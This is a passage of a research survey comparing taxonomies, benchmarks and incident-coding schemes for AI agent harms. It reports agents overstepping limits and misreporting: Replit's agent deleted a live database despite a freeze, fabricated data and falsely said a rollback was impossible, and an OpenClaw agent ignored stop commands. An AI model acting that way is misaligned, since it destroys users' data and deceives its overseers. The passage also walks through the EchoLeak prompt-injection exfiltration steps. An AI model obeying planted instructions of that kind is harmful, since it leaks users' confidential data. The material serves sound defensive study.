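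| Failure mode | Bypassed approval; action beyond the intended scope; harmful chain of individually harmless tool calls; message or file sent to the wrong recipient; risky automation with nobody watching | Destructive changes to the workspace; unsafe shell commands or scripts |
| Real-world harm | Compliance, legal and auditability harm | None |

*AgentDoG 1.5* (May 2026) adopts all of these, which brings the totals to 15, 21 and 11. It adds a category only when no existing one describes a risk precisely. Otherwise, it keeps the existing category and explains what it means for the new product. For example, "failure to validate tool outputs" now covers a coding agent that trusts a misleading test result.

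The additions came from people who studied what each product can do. Yang and colleagues cite the products' documentation and don't describe sorting a body of incidents. AgentDoG's pipeline had already produced over 100,000 synthetic traces, but these were unlikely to reveal that "bypassed approval" was missing, because the planner received only the original 32 categories.

The added category "action beyond the intended scope" overlaps with an existing one. Its example is an agent that deletes important directories after a vague request to clean up temporary files. This is nearly the same as the deleted-folder case, which already fitted "unconfirmed or over-privileged action". If a coding agent did this to a repository, "destructive changes to the workspace" would also fit. Coders can assign only one label per dimension, so they now have to choose among three plausible ones, and data loss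 still has no harm category.

AgentDoG 1.5 gives models a larger role in training the guards. GPT-5.4 writes a step-by-step explanation for each training example, and an automated method then selects the roughly 1,000 examples that most strengthen the desired judgments. Training on this small set is efficient, and the best version reaches 78.4% accuracy on ATBench, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.4. But a guard trained on GPT-5.4's explanations may also learn to miss the same things GPT-5.4 does.

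### VERA, where a model derives the categories

*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a model to build the taxonomy. Its system, VERA, starts with broad search terms from published work on agent safety. A model reads the papers it retrieves and extracts candidate risks, attack methods and environments. It adds a category when at least five distinct papers or attack scenarios support it, merges categories that differ only in wording, and deletes any that lose their support. It then looks for areas with little coverage and writes new search terms.

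After about 800 papers, VERA had 124 categories of risk, 77 of attack method and 30 of environment. Combining them produced 39,078 candidate goals, such as exposing a repository's protected credentials through a code-hosting workflow. Feng and colleagues kept 1,600 of these as working tests, about 13 per risk category.

VERA's list is closer to an automated review of papers by human researchers than to a model's own ideas about harm, so "written by a model" only partly describes it. The five-source rule should keep out categories that the model made up, but it also excludes harms that few people have written about. Destructive operations by coding agents, for example, were absent from the papers that Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed. VERA searched a different and probably more relevant literature, so it may well have done better, but a rule that counts sources will always lag behind users' experience.

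*LITMUS* (2026) had a similar limit. Its method searches scientific papers for evidence that a proposed use of AI carries a given risk, and it worked well for heavily documented risks but poorly for sparsely documented ones.

VERA's tests also depend on an attacker. Each scenario has two adversarial versions and a benign one, but the benign version checks only whether the agent completed its legitimate task. An agent that deleted a shared folder while completing the task could still pass. Feng and colleagues suggest extending the search to vulnerability databases, vendors' advisories and MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. That would keep the list current but strengthen its bias toward attacks.

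Feng and colleagues don't compare the 124 categories with a list that people wrote. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues found that model-written categories matched experts' labels better. That result is encouraging for using models to describe failures already present in a set of traces, but it doesn't show that a model can anticipate harms absent from them.

### The circularity objection

Models now appear at several stages of the same test, which creates a risk of circular results:

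1. A model lists the harms it can describe.
2. A model writes tests for the harms on that list, and for no others.
3. Filters discard cases that don't match their assigned category.
4. A similar model, or code that it wrote, checks whether the listed harm occurred.
5. Researchers report how much of the list the tests cover.

Suppose agents cause 20 kinds of harm and the model lists 12 of them. Tests for all 12 would cover 100% of the list but only 60% of the kinds of harm, and the results would not show that eight were missing.

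*MirrorGuard* (2026) comes close to this pattern. A model generated its test tasks, and the researchers then sorted them into eight risk classes, refining the classes until few tasks were left uncategorized. They used the result as evidence that the benchmark was diverse and comprehensive. But because the classes were adjusted to fit the tasks, the result can show that the tasks are varied but not that they include the harms that matter.

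Step 4 is a problem even when the check is rigorous. VERA's verifiers inspect the state of the email server or repository after each run, which is much better evidence than an agent's own account. But each verifier checks for only one harm, named in advance. And when the model playing the attacker reports that its attack failed, VERA records a failure without running the verifier, so any harm the attacker doesn't recognize goes uncounted.

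People who write both a list and its tests face the same problem, as the missing data-loss category shows. Using models may also introduce correlated errors, because two calls to the same model draw on the same training, while two specialists have usually worked in different places and seen different things go wrong.

Direct evidence of shared blind spots is scarce. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared human experts' risk estimates with those of a model playing several experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the researchers caution that this could reflect less diversity among the simulated experts rather than real agreement. Both groups estimated risks that someone had already named, so the study did not test which risks either group would have left out.

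Tests of guard models provide some indirect evidence that what they learn is partly specific to the pipeline used to train them. Feng and colleagues trained a guard on VERA's data, and its accuracy on VERA's own test rose from 67.0% to 93.0%. On R-Judge, an outside benchmark, it reached 61.7%, compared with 59.4% for the original guard. It caught far more of R-Judge's unsafe cases but evidently also raised many more false alarms. AgentDoG's guard scored 92.8% on the original ATBench but only 49.0% on VERA.

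The results from ATBench suggest the opposite. Li, Luo and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 synthetic traces, and its accuracy on R-Judge, which they describe as built from real agents' records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. Models also don't always do well on tests they wrote. A version of Qwen3-235B, the model that generated ATBench's traces, correctly classified only 59.2% of them as safe or unsafe. Models can clearly learn from synthetic traces about the harms the traces contain, but the objection is that the traces leave out other harms, and none of these scores measures that.

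### How good are the replies?

The best argument for model-written tests is that they provide breadth with little effort. In *SIRAJ*, Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) gave a model broad risk categories and a description of an agent's tools, and asked for specific outcomes. The model turned "leak sensitive information" into outcomes such as leaking a social security number or leaking company credentials. Their method produced about 2.5 times as many different outcomes as the baselines. This would be very useful to a tester who has to write cases for dozens of agents. But all the outcomes fall within the categories that Zhou and colleagues supplied.

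Researchers can also seed the process with recorded incidents. *CART* (2026), a system for attacking models automatically, includes 57 case studies from MITRE ATLAS among its 76 curated cases. These are real events, but only ones that fit a catalogue of attacks. The best evidence that records help comes from the earlier study of software repositories, in which repeated refinement covered far more real cases than a model's knowledge alone. Researchers could easily run a similar comparison for agent harms by giving the same pipeline incident records in one condition and none in the other.

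Human review catches errors well, as ATBench's 129 corrected traces show, but it is much less suited to finding omissions because reviewers usually see only what the model produced. In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), people judged 93% of a model's proposed risks correct, although agreement between the annotators was only fair. A list could score 100% on that measure and still omit half of the risks. Reviewers are more likely to notice a gap if they examine the product before they see the list, roughly as Yang and colleagues did with OpenClaw.

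Using different models should reduce shared errors, and some evidence suggests that models err differently. Four models from different companies checked the original 500 ATBench traces and disagreed about whether 227 of them were safe. Human experts then reviewed all 227. People also checked a fifth of the traces the models agreed on and found no mistakes. This is good support for using several judges, but all four models worked from the same list of categories, so their disagreement can't show whether different models would write different lists.

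### Measuring the blind spot

An experiment could test this directly. Researchers would ask several models from different companies, and several groups of people, to write lists of agent harms. Every list would have the same number of categories, since a longer list covers more by default. They would then collect incidents that happened after the models' training data ended, from bug reports and support tickets as well as news stories. For each list, coders who didn't know who had written it would try to place every incident in one of its categories, with "none of these" as an option.

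The share of incidents that fit no category in a list measures that list's gaps, and the overlap between the incidents that two models' lists miss shows whether the models have the same gaps. Suppose there are 200 incidents and each list misses 40. If the misses were independent, both lists would miss about eight of the same incidents (20% of 20% of 200). If they shared 30 misses, using a second model would add little. Some harms are hard for anyone to foresee, so the researchers should also compare this overlap with the overlap between a model's list and a human one. A much larger overlap between models would be strong evidence for the circularity objection, while a similar overlap would suggest that the problem is writing lists without records, whoever writes them.

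The judges need a separate test. Researchers could rebuild the missed incidents as traces, mix them with harmless traces, and give the full set to each pipeline's usual judge with its usual instructions. A judge that labels most of the incident traces unsafe could still alert people to harms outside the list. If it labels them safe, the pipeline would miss those harms even when an agent caused them during a test.

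## Two agent incidents coded in the MIT, AI Incident Database and MITRE ATLAS schemes

Someone recording an agent incident can usually use an existing classification scheme. Three common choices are the MIT AI Risk Repository, the classifications in the AI Incident Database (AIID), and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Coding the same two incidents in all three shows how much information each scheme keeps. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, with no attacker involved. A month earlier, researchers had published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that harmed no known customer. *The Agent Incident Registry* uses the same pair to explain why it separates realized harm from demonstrated capability.

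### Replit's deleted database

Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was partway through a 12-day experiment in "vibe coding", or building software by describing it in ordinary language. According to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, he told Replit's agent more than once to freeze the code and to ask permission before changing anything. Fortune (2025) describes a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems.

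The agent deleted the live database despite the freeze. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze was evidently an instruction rather than a technical lock, since the agent's commands went through. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the agent reportedly fabricated data and test results, and wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible, which delayed the recovery. Press reports put the number of invented users at about 4,000.

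The agent later wrote that Lemkin had told it to ask permission, adding, "And I ignored all of it." This is good evidence that the instruction existed, but it is not a reliable explanation of why the agent broke it.

It's also unclear how much data SaaStr lost for good. The AIID describes "significant data loss" and a delayed recovery, but the automated explanation in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss". The safest coding is a realized harm of uncertain duration.

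### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats. It searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) explains that researchers at Aim Labs found a way to exploit this search with a single email, which looked like an ordinary business message but contained instructions for the model. If the recipient later asked Copilot a related question, the search could retrieve the email, and Copilot would then put confidential data in the address of a link or image. The user's browser could send that address to the attacker automatically.

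"Zero-click" means the victim didn't have to click on anything malicious, though *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that the victim still had to ask Copilot a question.

Aim Labs reported the attack to Microsoft, which rated the vulnerability critical, fixed it in May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Aim Labs published its findings in June. It belongs to a company that sells security tools for AI, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025). GCVE's vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the technical impact as "total" and exploitation as "none".

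In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral call the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. *The Agent Incident Registry* cites the paper but codes the event as demonstrated, because nobody documented harm to a customer. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the exploit involved a real product but no known victims.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT repository collects risks that researchers at MIT FutureTech extracted from published frameworks and sorted under two taxonomies, one for causes and one for subject areas. It has grown since Rao and colleagues used it. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) gives the current total as 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Many frameworks cover the same dangers, so this total probably counts some risks more than once. Because every entry comes from a framework, the repository omits any harm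 that no framework mentions, however often it happens.

The causal taxonomy has three fields:

- entity, or who is presented as the main cause (human, AI or other)
- intent, or whether the outcome was expected or unexpected "from pursuing a goal" (intentional, unintentional or other)
- timing, or when the risk occurs (before deployment, after deployment or other).

The AIID lists the Replit incident as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. It marks these codes "machine-classified", meaning that software assigned them. We assigned the EchoLeak codes discussed below.

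Coding the entity in the Replit incident as "AI" is defensible because the agent issued the commands. "Human" would also be defensible, because the company had built a product in which an agent could delete a live database during a freeze. Coders fill in this field according to how the risk "is presented", so their choice depends partly on whether the journalist blamed the agent or the company.

A coder has to decide whose goal determines intent. Neither Lemkin nor Replit wanted the deletion, so by their goals it was unintentional. The agent's own goal is harder to establish. If it was carrying out a maintenance task it had invented, as OWASP describes, then deleted data was a predictable result of the command it chose, and a coder who judged intent by the agent's goal could code the deletion as intentional.

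The field also can't record whether the agent broke an explicit instruction. The agent in the deleted-folder example misread a vague request, while Replit's agent had been clearly told not to act, yet both cases are coded as unintentional. A better question for agents would be whether the user had forbidden the action. Coders can answer that from the transcript without guessing the agent's state of mind, much as Al Hasan and Biswas did with their category for constraint violations.

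The natural codes for EchoLeak are human, intentional and post-deployment, because the attack depends on someone writing a malicious email. But Copilot retrieved the data and prepared the link, which could justify coding the entity as AI and the intent as unintentional.

The domain taxonomy has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Golpayegani and colleagues describe it as focused on consequences, but it also includes a cause ("malicious actors") and failures. EchoLeak therefore fits privacy and security by its consequence and malicious actors by its cause. Privacy and security is the better choice because it describes what the attack could do.

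The version shown in the AIID divides these domains into 23 subdomains, and MIT has since added one for multi-agent risks. The software put the Replit incident in subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness". That label implies the agent was unable to follow the instruction, which the public reports don't establish. The main alternative, a subdomain for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals, implies even more about the agent's motives. The record lists only one subdomain, so the codes don't capture the false claim about the rollback.

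### Five incidents with the same causal code

The three fields allow 27 combinations, but far fewer are useful for agent incidents. Timing hardly varies in an incident database, because nearly every record concerns a system already in use. If there was no attacker, coders will also usually choose "AI" and "unintentional". The cases below, four of them from Wang and colleagues' corpus, would all plausibly get the same code as the Replit incident.

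| Incident | What the person wanted | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | No changes without permission | Deleted a live database and misreported the options for recovery |
| PocketOS | Work in a test environment | Found a powerful access token and deleted the live database |
| OpenClaw inbox | The agent to stop | Ignored the commands and went on deleting emails |
| Operator | To find cheap eggs | Bought a dozen |
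| Apple notifications | A summary of the news | Announced a darts champion before the final |

These cases need different remedies. A narrower access token would have helped PocketOS, and a working stop button would have saved the inbox. A confirmation step would have prevented the egg purchase. None of these measures would have corrected the darts result. The domain taxonomy classifies the darts case separately as misinformation, but would probably group most of the others under system failures.

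This result is reasonable for a taxonomy that has to cover everything from biased hiring software to environmental damage. It is a problem for studying agents, because most of the differences that matter fall under one code.

### CSET and GMF classifications in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* describes MIT's scheme and two others. Outside organizations contributed all three and remain responsible for them. Researchers built the other two by working with incidents, so those schemes record more about what happened in each case.

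The first comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. It records the type of harm, who suffered it and the sector where the system was used. It also separates tangible from intangible harm, and harm that occurred (a "harm event") from harm that could reasonably have occurred (a "harm issue"). Under this scheme, the Replit incident is a tangible harm event with SaaStr as a victim, and EchoLeak is a harm issue without a victim.

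Coders using CSET's scheme also judge the system's autonomy. Replit's agent acted without approval, so its autonomy was high. The autonomy in EchoLeak is less clear because a person asked the question that set off the attack, but nobody chose to retrieve the malicious email or send the data.

The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy records a system's purpose, its technology and the technical causes of the incident, and separates known causes from potential ones.

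| GMF field | Replit | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Write and run software | Answer questions from company documents |
| Method | Language model with access to a database | Language model with document retrieval |
| Known technical failure | Not established | The model followed instructions in a retrieved email, and Microsoft's filter missed them |
| Potential technical failure | The agent lost track of the freeze or gave it too little weight | None needed |

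The cause of EchoLeak is better documented, although it harmed nobody, because security researchers publish how an attack works so that others can fix the vulnerability. Lemkin could describe what he lost and the agent's replies, but he couldn't see why the model deleted the database.

Neither incident has these codes in the AIID. Incident 1152 has only the MIT classification, and EchoLeak doesn't appear to have an incident record. The database archives news reports about EchoLeak, but their pages don't link to an incident, whereas the page for Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025) links to Incident 1152. EchoLeak's omission is consistent with the database's focus on harms and near harms, since nobody is known to have attempted the attack on a customer.

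*The Agent Incident Registry* compared what several repositories require in each record. In the AIID, autonomy and technical causes appear only in the optional CSET and GMF classifications. Of the repositories examined, only the registry itself consistently required records to state the agent's role, autonomy and tools, how the problem entered, and whether a safeguard worked. Even so, its records have gaps on tool access.

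The fields that editors fill in can also be hard to use. Incident 1152 lists SaaStr, Lemkin and the database's end users as harmed, along with "developers using Replit in production environments". Those developers may have lost confidence in the product, but the description doesn't mention any of them losing data, apart from Lemkin. Counting victims from this field would overstate the damage.

### CSET's six mechanisms of harm

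CSET researchers used their scheme to annotate more than 200 AIID incidents, tracing the chain of events from a deployed system to the harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) derives six mechanisms from the patterns in those chains.

| Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|
| Harm by design: the developer built the system to do harm | AI failure: the system makes an error, malfunctions or is biased |
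| Misuse: a user turns an ordinary system to harm | Failure of human oversight: a supervisor doesn't catch or correct a problem |
| Attack: somebody compromises the system | Integration harm: a working system does damage in the wrong setting |

The original incidents were not a random sample, so Hoffmann checked the mechanisms against 200 randomly sampled incidents. AI failure was the most common, at 89 incidents. Another 48 could have been either misuse or harm by design, because it was unclear from public reports whether the system had been built for harm or only used for it. Hoffmann concludes that the six mechanisms comprehensively describe the pathways to harm in the database. The second sample makes that more credible, but Hoffmann reports no figure for coding agreement, and categories as broad as "AI failure" can fit many different kinds of incidents.

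The Replit agent's deletion of data is an AI failure, as is the best-known example in Hoffmann's report, the COMPAS algorithm, which wrongly labeled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The category doesn't distinguish a system that gave judges bad advice from one that destroyed data itself. A failure of human oversight was arguably not the mechanism in Replit's case, because Lemkin had told the agent to ask first and it gave him nothing to review.

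EchoLeak is an attack, although the definition of an attack strictly requires harm. Hoffmann applies the definition loosely, using similar experiments as examples, and notes that most attacks in the AIID took place in experimental settings and harmed nobody. The number of attacks in the database is therefore a risky measure of damage.

Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum that runs from unforeseeable accidents through negligence and recklessness to deliberate harm. Because outsiders rarely know what a company considered before launch, borderline cases count as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. The Replit incident could fall anywhere from accidental to negligent, depending on what Replit's engineers knew about the agent's ability to ignore a freeze. The two-column table can't show these degrees of intent, and a more detailed one would need evidence that companies seldom publish.

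### How MITRE ATLAS describes an attack

ATLAS breaks an attack into tactics and techniques. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage, such as gaining access or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS case studies list the steps of real attacks and demonstrations, with the technique used at each step.

The catalogue has grown quickly. In September 2025 it had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). The July 2026 edition of *ATLAS* has 16 tactics. EC-Council, a security training organization, citing MITRE, gives totals of 170 techniques (presumably including sub-techniques) and 57 case studies.

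Much of the growth concerns agents. The September release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, which MITRE developed with the security company Zenity. They include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and using its tools to send data out. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a longer project that contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies. The project's 16 partners include banks, security vendors and Microsoft. Several of the same companies also contributed to OWASP's agentic list, so agreement between the two catalogues is not independent evidence.

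Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity level:

- feasible, if it has worked in a research setting
- demonstrated, if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system
- realized, if a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

EchoLeak is easy to describe in these terms, although each step needs its own code.

| Step | Closest technique | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| An email carries hidden instructions | Indirect prompt injection | Good |
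| The email waits where Copilot's search will find it | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Fairly good |
| Copilot gathers confidential documents | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases | Good |
| The answer carries data out in a link | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, or LLM Response Rendering | Depends on the coder |

For the second step, MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* describes an attacker planting content where an agent's tool will retrieve it, possibly worded to match common queries. This is close to EchoLeak if the coder counts Copilot's search as a tool.

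The last step of EchoLeak is harder to code. MITRE ATLAS's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes an agent that hides data in the inputs to a tool, for example by sending an email. *LLM Response Rendering* covers leaks that occur when a program displays a model's answer. The second technique fits better because the browser sent the data when it loaded an address that Copilot had written. Someone who codes only from the headline "agent leaks data" would probably choose the first.

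ATLAS assigns maturity levels to techniques rather than to individual cases, which can mislead when cases are coded. In February 2026, MITRE rated exfiltration through an agent's tools as realized. If a coder chose that technique for EchoLeak, a reader could easily conclude that EchoLeak itself had victims.

### Why ATLAS has no code for Replit

The definitions of all 16 ATLAS tactics begin with "The adversary is", but Replit's deletion had no adversary. The nearest technique, MITRE D3FEND's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, matches the mechanism of the deletion almost exactly, but it describes "adversaries" who use an agent's tools to destroy data.

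A coder could use the technique anyway, but any later count would then include an accident as an attack. The coder could also treat the agent as the adversary and might then code the false claim about the rollback as an attempt to avoid detection, but this would assign the agent motives that nobody has shown it had. The best of the three options is to record that no technique applies.

The definition of "realized" also requires a threat actor, so the Replit deletion can't count as evidence that agents destroy data in the real world. In February 2026, seven months after Lemkin lost his database, MITRE still rated data destruction through agent tools as only "demonstrated". A later or undated copy of the catalogue, insidejob's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, rates it as "realized" and refers to real attacks.

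ATLAS can still help prevent incidents like Replit's. MITRE's suggested mitigations for data destruction include tighter permissions on tools and human approval for the agent's actions, and either might have saved the database. Two of its other suggestions, restricting tools when the agent handles untrusted data and filtering the agent's inputs and outputs, would probably have helped less because the agent wasn't following malicious text.

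Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, also criticizes ATLAS for largely excluding failures without an attacker, and proposes nine broader domains. Huwyler sorted 133 AIID incidents reported between May and November 2025 into these domains, and all of them fit. But the Replit incident, which dates from that period, doesn't clearly fit any of the nine. The closest is "Unreliable outputs", whose five subtypes concern false, illogical or unsafe content. None describes an agent that deletes something, so a coder would have to stretch the definition to include the incident.

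### MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw

In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published a rapid investigation of the open-source agent OpenClaw. It covered four cases:

- A researcher found hundreds of control panels exposed on the internet, which gave access to stored passwords and keys.
- Researchers published a poisoned add-on that could run code on a user's machine. Its download count passed 4,000 within an hour.
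- Another researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could lead to control of the user's computer.
- The security company HiddenLayer used a web page to plant lasting instructions in the agent, which then took orders from a remote server.

MITRE mapped each case to ATLAS and identified seven new techniques. It also graphed the attack paths to find the techniques that recurred, which Sundar (2026) calls "chokepoint techniques" in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. This is a sensible use of case studies, because blocking a step that several attacks share gives more protection than blocking a step used only once.

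The evidence for "likeliest" is much weaker. MITRE uses maturity as a stand-in for real-world likelihood, but all four cases were demonstrations by researchers, who choose targets and methods for their own reasons. The techniques that recur in them may or may not be common among criminals.

The investigation also shows how the unit of analysis determines what a scheme can record. The OpenClaw agent that deleted a Meta director's emails harmed a user of the same product, but the incident would add nothing to a graph of attack paths. MITRE does list OpenClaw's failure to require approval for destructive operations as a weakness, but describes it as a problem when untrusted memory influences the agent. The weakness is just as dangerous when the agent makes an ordinary mistake.

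### A search for threats missing from ATLAS

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, looked for threats that ATLAS lacked. They collected 93 threats, 26 from ATLAS's own incidents, 12 from the AIID and 55 from published research. They used a system built on GPT-4o to extract attack methods and vulnerabilities from more than 300 articles, and added vulnerability data from 854 software repositories.

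The study reports several threats that ATLAS did not cover at the time, including stealing a commercial model by querying it repeatedly, recovering private data that a model has memorized, and using a model's own preferences between answers to refine an attack on it. This is good evidence that a catalogue can lag behind the research literature, even within its own subject. ATLAS has expanded considerably since, so some of these gaps may have closed.

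But the search could only find more attacks, because Foundjem and colleagues define a threat as something that exploits a vulnerability to damage an asset, and their extraction system looked for attackers' tactics. An agent that deletes a database by mistake doesn't fit this definition because it exploits no vulnerability. Even the 12 threats from the AIID, which contains many accidents, had to meet the definition. To find out whether ATLAS misses failures like Replit's, researchers would have to start with cases where users were harmed and check which ones match no ATLAS technique.

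### What a crosswalk loses

The table lists the codes for both incidents. OWASP's agentic list would add one more code for each, since it uses Replit to illustrate ASI10 and a variant of EchoLeak to illustrate ASI01.

| Scheme | Replit | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, causal | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | Human, intentional, post-deployment (AI and unintentional also defensible) |
| MIT, domain | System safety, failures and limitations (7.3) | Privacy and security |
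| CSET, harm | Tangible harm event | Harm issue |
| CSET, mechanism | AI failure | Attack |
| GMF, known failure | Not established | Model followed instructions in an email |
| MITRE ATLAS | No technique | At least four techniques |
| Agent Incident Registry, outcome | Realized | Demonstrated |

Each incident has to be coded separately in each scheme because no row contains enough information to derive the others. For example, "AI failure" doesn't imply a tangible harm, and "privacy and security" doesn't identify any of EchoLeak's four steps.

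The loss is easiest to see in counts. Suppose a database has 60 incidents in one category, "privacy leak", and a new scheme splits it into leaks caused by attackers, leaks during ordinary use and leaks of memorized training data. The crosswalk correctly links the old category to all three new ones. The figures below are invented.

| Method | Attack | Ordinary use | Memorized data |
|---|---|---|---|
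| Read and recode each incident | 10 | 45 | 5 |
| Assign every incident to all three | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Divide the total equally | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Use only the "closest" category | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first row contains information about the incidents. The conversion rule produced the other three, although a chart of them would look just as authoritative. Converting in the opposite direction gives the right total of 60, but the merged category alone isn't enough to recover the original split.

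Schemes can define the same term differently, so a mapping that looks one-to-one can still be wrong. "Realized" requires a harmed party in *The Agent Incident Registry* but a threat actor in ATLAS, so the Replit incident meets only the first definition. Huwyler's "misuse" includes prompt injection, which Hoffmann would often code as an attack. "Unintentional" refers to people's intentions in CSET's mechanisms, but to an unexpected outcome in MIT's taxonomy.

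*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) offers a partial solution. It links the leakage of personal data to seven other frameworks and labels each link. Four are exact matches, including the one to MIT's privacy subdomain, two are close and one is narrow. A separate field records how the leak happens, because the same leakage rate can be more severe in one case than in another. In the audits, a model gets the worst severity score if it reveals memorized personal data in 30% of trials, but the threshold is 60% for data that a user put into the conversation. A 40% leakage rate would therefore get the worst score only for memorized data, and a crosswalk that kept only "privacy leak" would not show which kind of leak occurred.

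## Auditing agent safety benchmarks against OWASP's agentic categories

In a coverage audit, an auditor assigns each test in a benchmark to a category in a fixed list, such as ASI01 to ASI10, and looks for categories with no tests. The results are easy to overstate because many audits count a category as covered once it has a single test.

### How to carry out an audit

The auditor first chooses which version of the list to use. OWASP has added threats to its agentic list since the first version, and the Top 10 divides the subject differently, so a claim that a benchmark "covers OWASP" means little without a version number.

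Auditors next need a written rule for when a benchmark covers a category. A lenient rule requires only one test in the category. A stricter rule might require tests in several situations, or tests both with and without an attacker. The rule also has to define partial coverage, or auditors will count doubtful cases as covered.

The auditor then maps each test to OWASP's categories by what the test does, since titles can mislead. It helps to record the starting situation, what triggers the failure, which action the test checks, and what counts as failing. Because the categories overlap, a second person should map a sample without seeing the first person's labels.

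The report should list partial and empty cells separately, with a reason for each. A cell may be empty because the designers chose a narrower subject, because their test environment couldn't support the test, or because they overlooked it.

### ACE measured against three lists

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes an audit of its own test suite, ACE. ACE contains 4,047 recorded sessions, some of them under attack, in which Anthropic's coding agent works with real tools. The researchers wanted to know whether attack detectors improve if they see the agent's requests to the operating system as well as its messages and tool calls. ACE therefore tests monitors rather than agents, but an auditor can map it in the same way.

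King and colleagues group the attacks into 12 "mechanics", such as reading stored credentials or exhausting the machine's resources. They compare these with 25 categories, made up of the ten in OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications and threats T1 to T15. They count a category as "represented" if at least one mechanic involves an attack that belongs in it. ACE represents 11 categories, partly covers three and omits 11. The abstract's figure of 14 out of 25 includes the three partial ones.

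The 11 categories overlap, so a single test can count toward several. A planted instruction that makes the agent run a shell command, for example, counts toward prompt injection, excessive agency, tool misuse and unexpected code execution. The mapping is also inconsistent in places. The summary lists all 12 mechanics under tool misuse, but the table of mechanics gives that label to only six.

None of the categories in the newer Top 10 is more recent than ACE, so we can also use ACE's documentation for a small worked audit against ASI01 to ASI10. We made the mapping below ourselves, using the evidence rules for each code in *The Agent Incident Registry* and King and colleagues' definitions of "represented" and "partial".

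| Category | Closest test in ACE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text in a tool description or web page redirects the agent | Represented |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse & Exploitation | The agent uses permitted tools to send data to an attacker | Represented |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent reads stored credentials, but no test involves logins or delegated identities | Partial |
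| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Tool servers contain malicious changes, planted in copies of 31 real products | Represented |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | A planted instruction makes the agent run a shell command | Represented |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | A poisoned memory file affects a new session | Represented |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | None, because each session has one agent | Empty |
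| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Poisoned memory carries an attack into a later session, but never to another agent | Partial |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | None, because nobody acts on the agent's output | Empty |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent writes something unrelated to its task, on an attacker's instruction | Partial |

Some of these decisions are debatable. The registry's rule for ASI05 requires a command to run where it shouldn't have been able to, but ACE's agent had a shell tool from the start, so a strict auditor could reasonably mark that cell partial.

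The choice of list changes the score considerably, although the tests stay the same.

| List | Represented | Partial | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 to ASI10 (our mapping) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 3 | 2 |
| T1 to T15 | 5 of 15 (33%) | 3 | 7 |
| T1 to T15 plus the 2025 list for language-model applications | 11 of 25 (44%) | 3 | 11 |

ACE looks better on the Top 10 mostly because the older list has more rows for things ACE doesn't test, including three for multi-agent systems. The Top 10 also has no separate row for one of ACE's strengths, its attacks that corrupt audit logs, which count under T8 in the older list.

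### InjecAgent measured against incident records

*The Agent Incident Registry* audits InjecAgent, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, against its own records of public incidents. InjecAgent pairs each of 17 tools that a user might need with each of 62 attacks, for a total of 1,054 cases. In each case, a tool's response contains an attacker's instruction, and the agent fails if it calls the tool the attacker wants.

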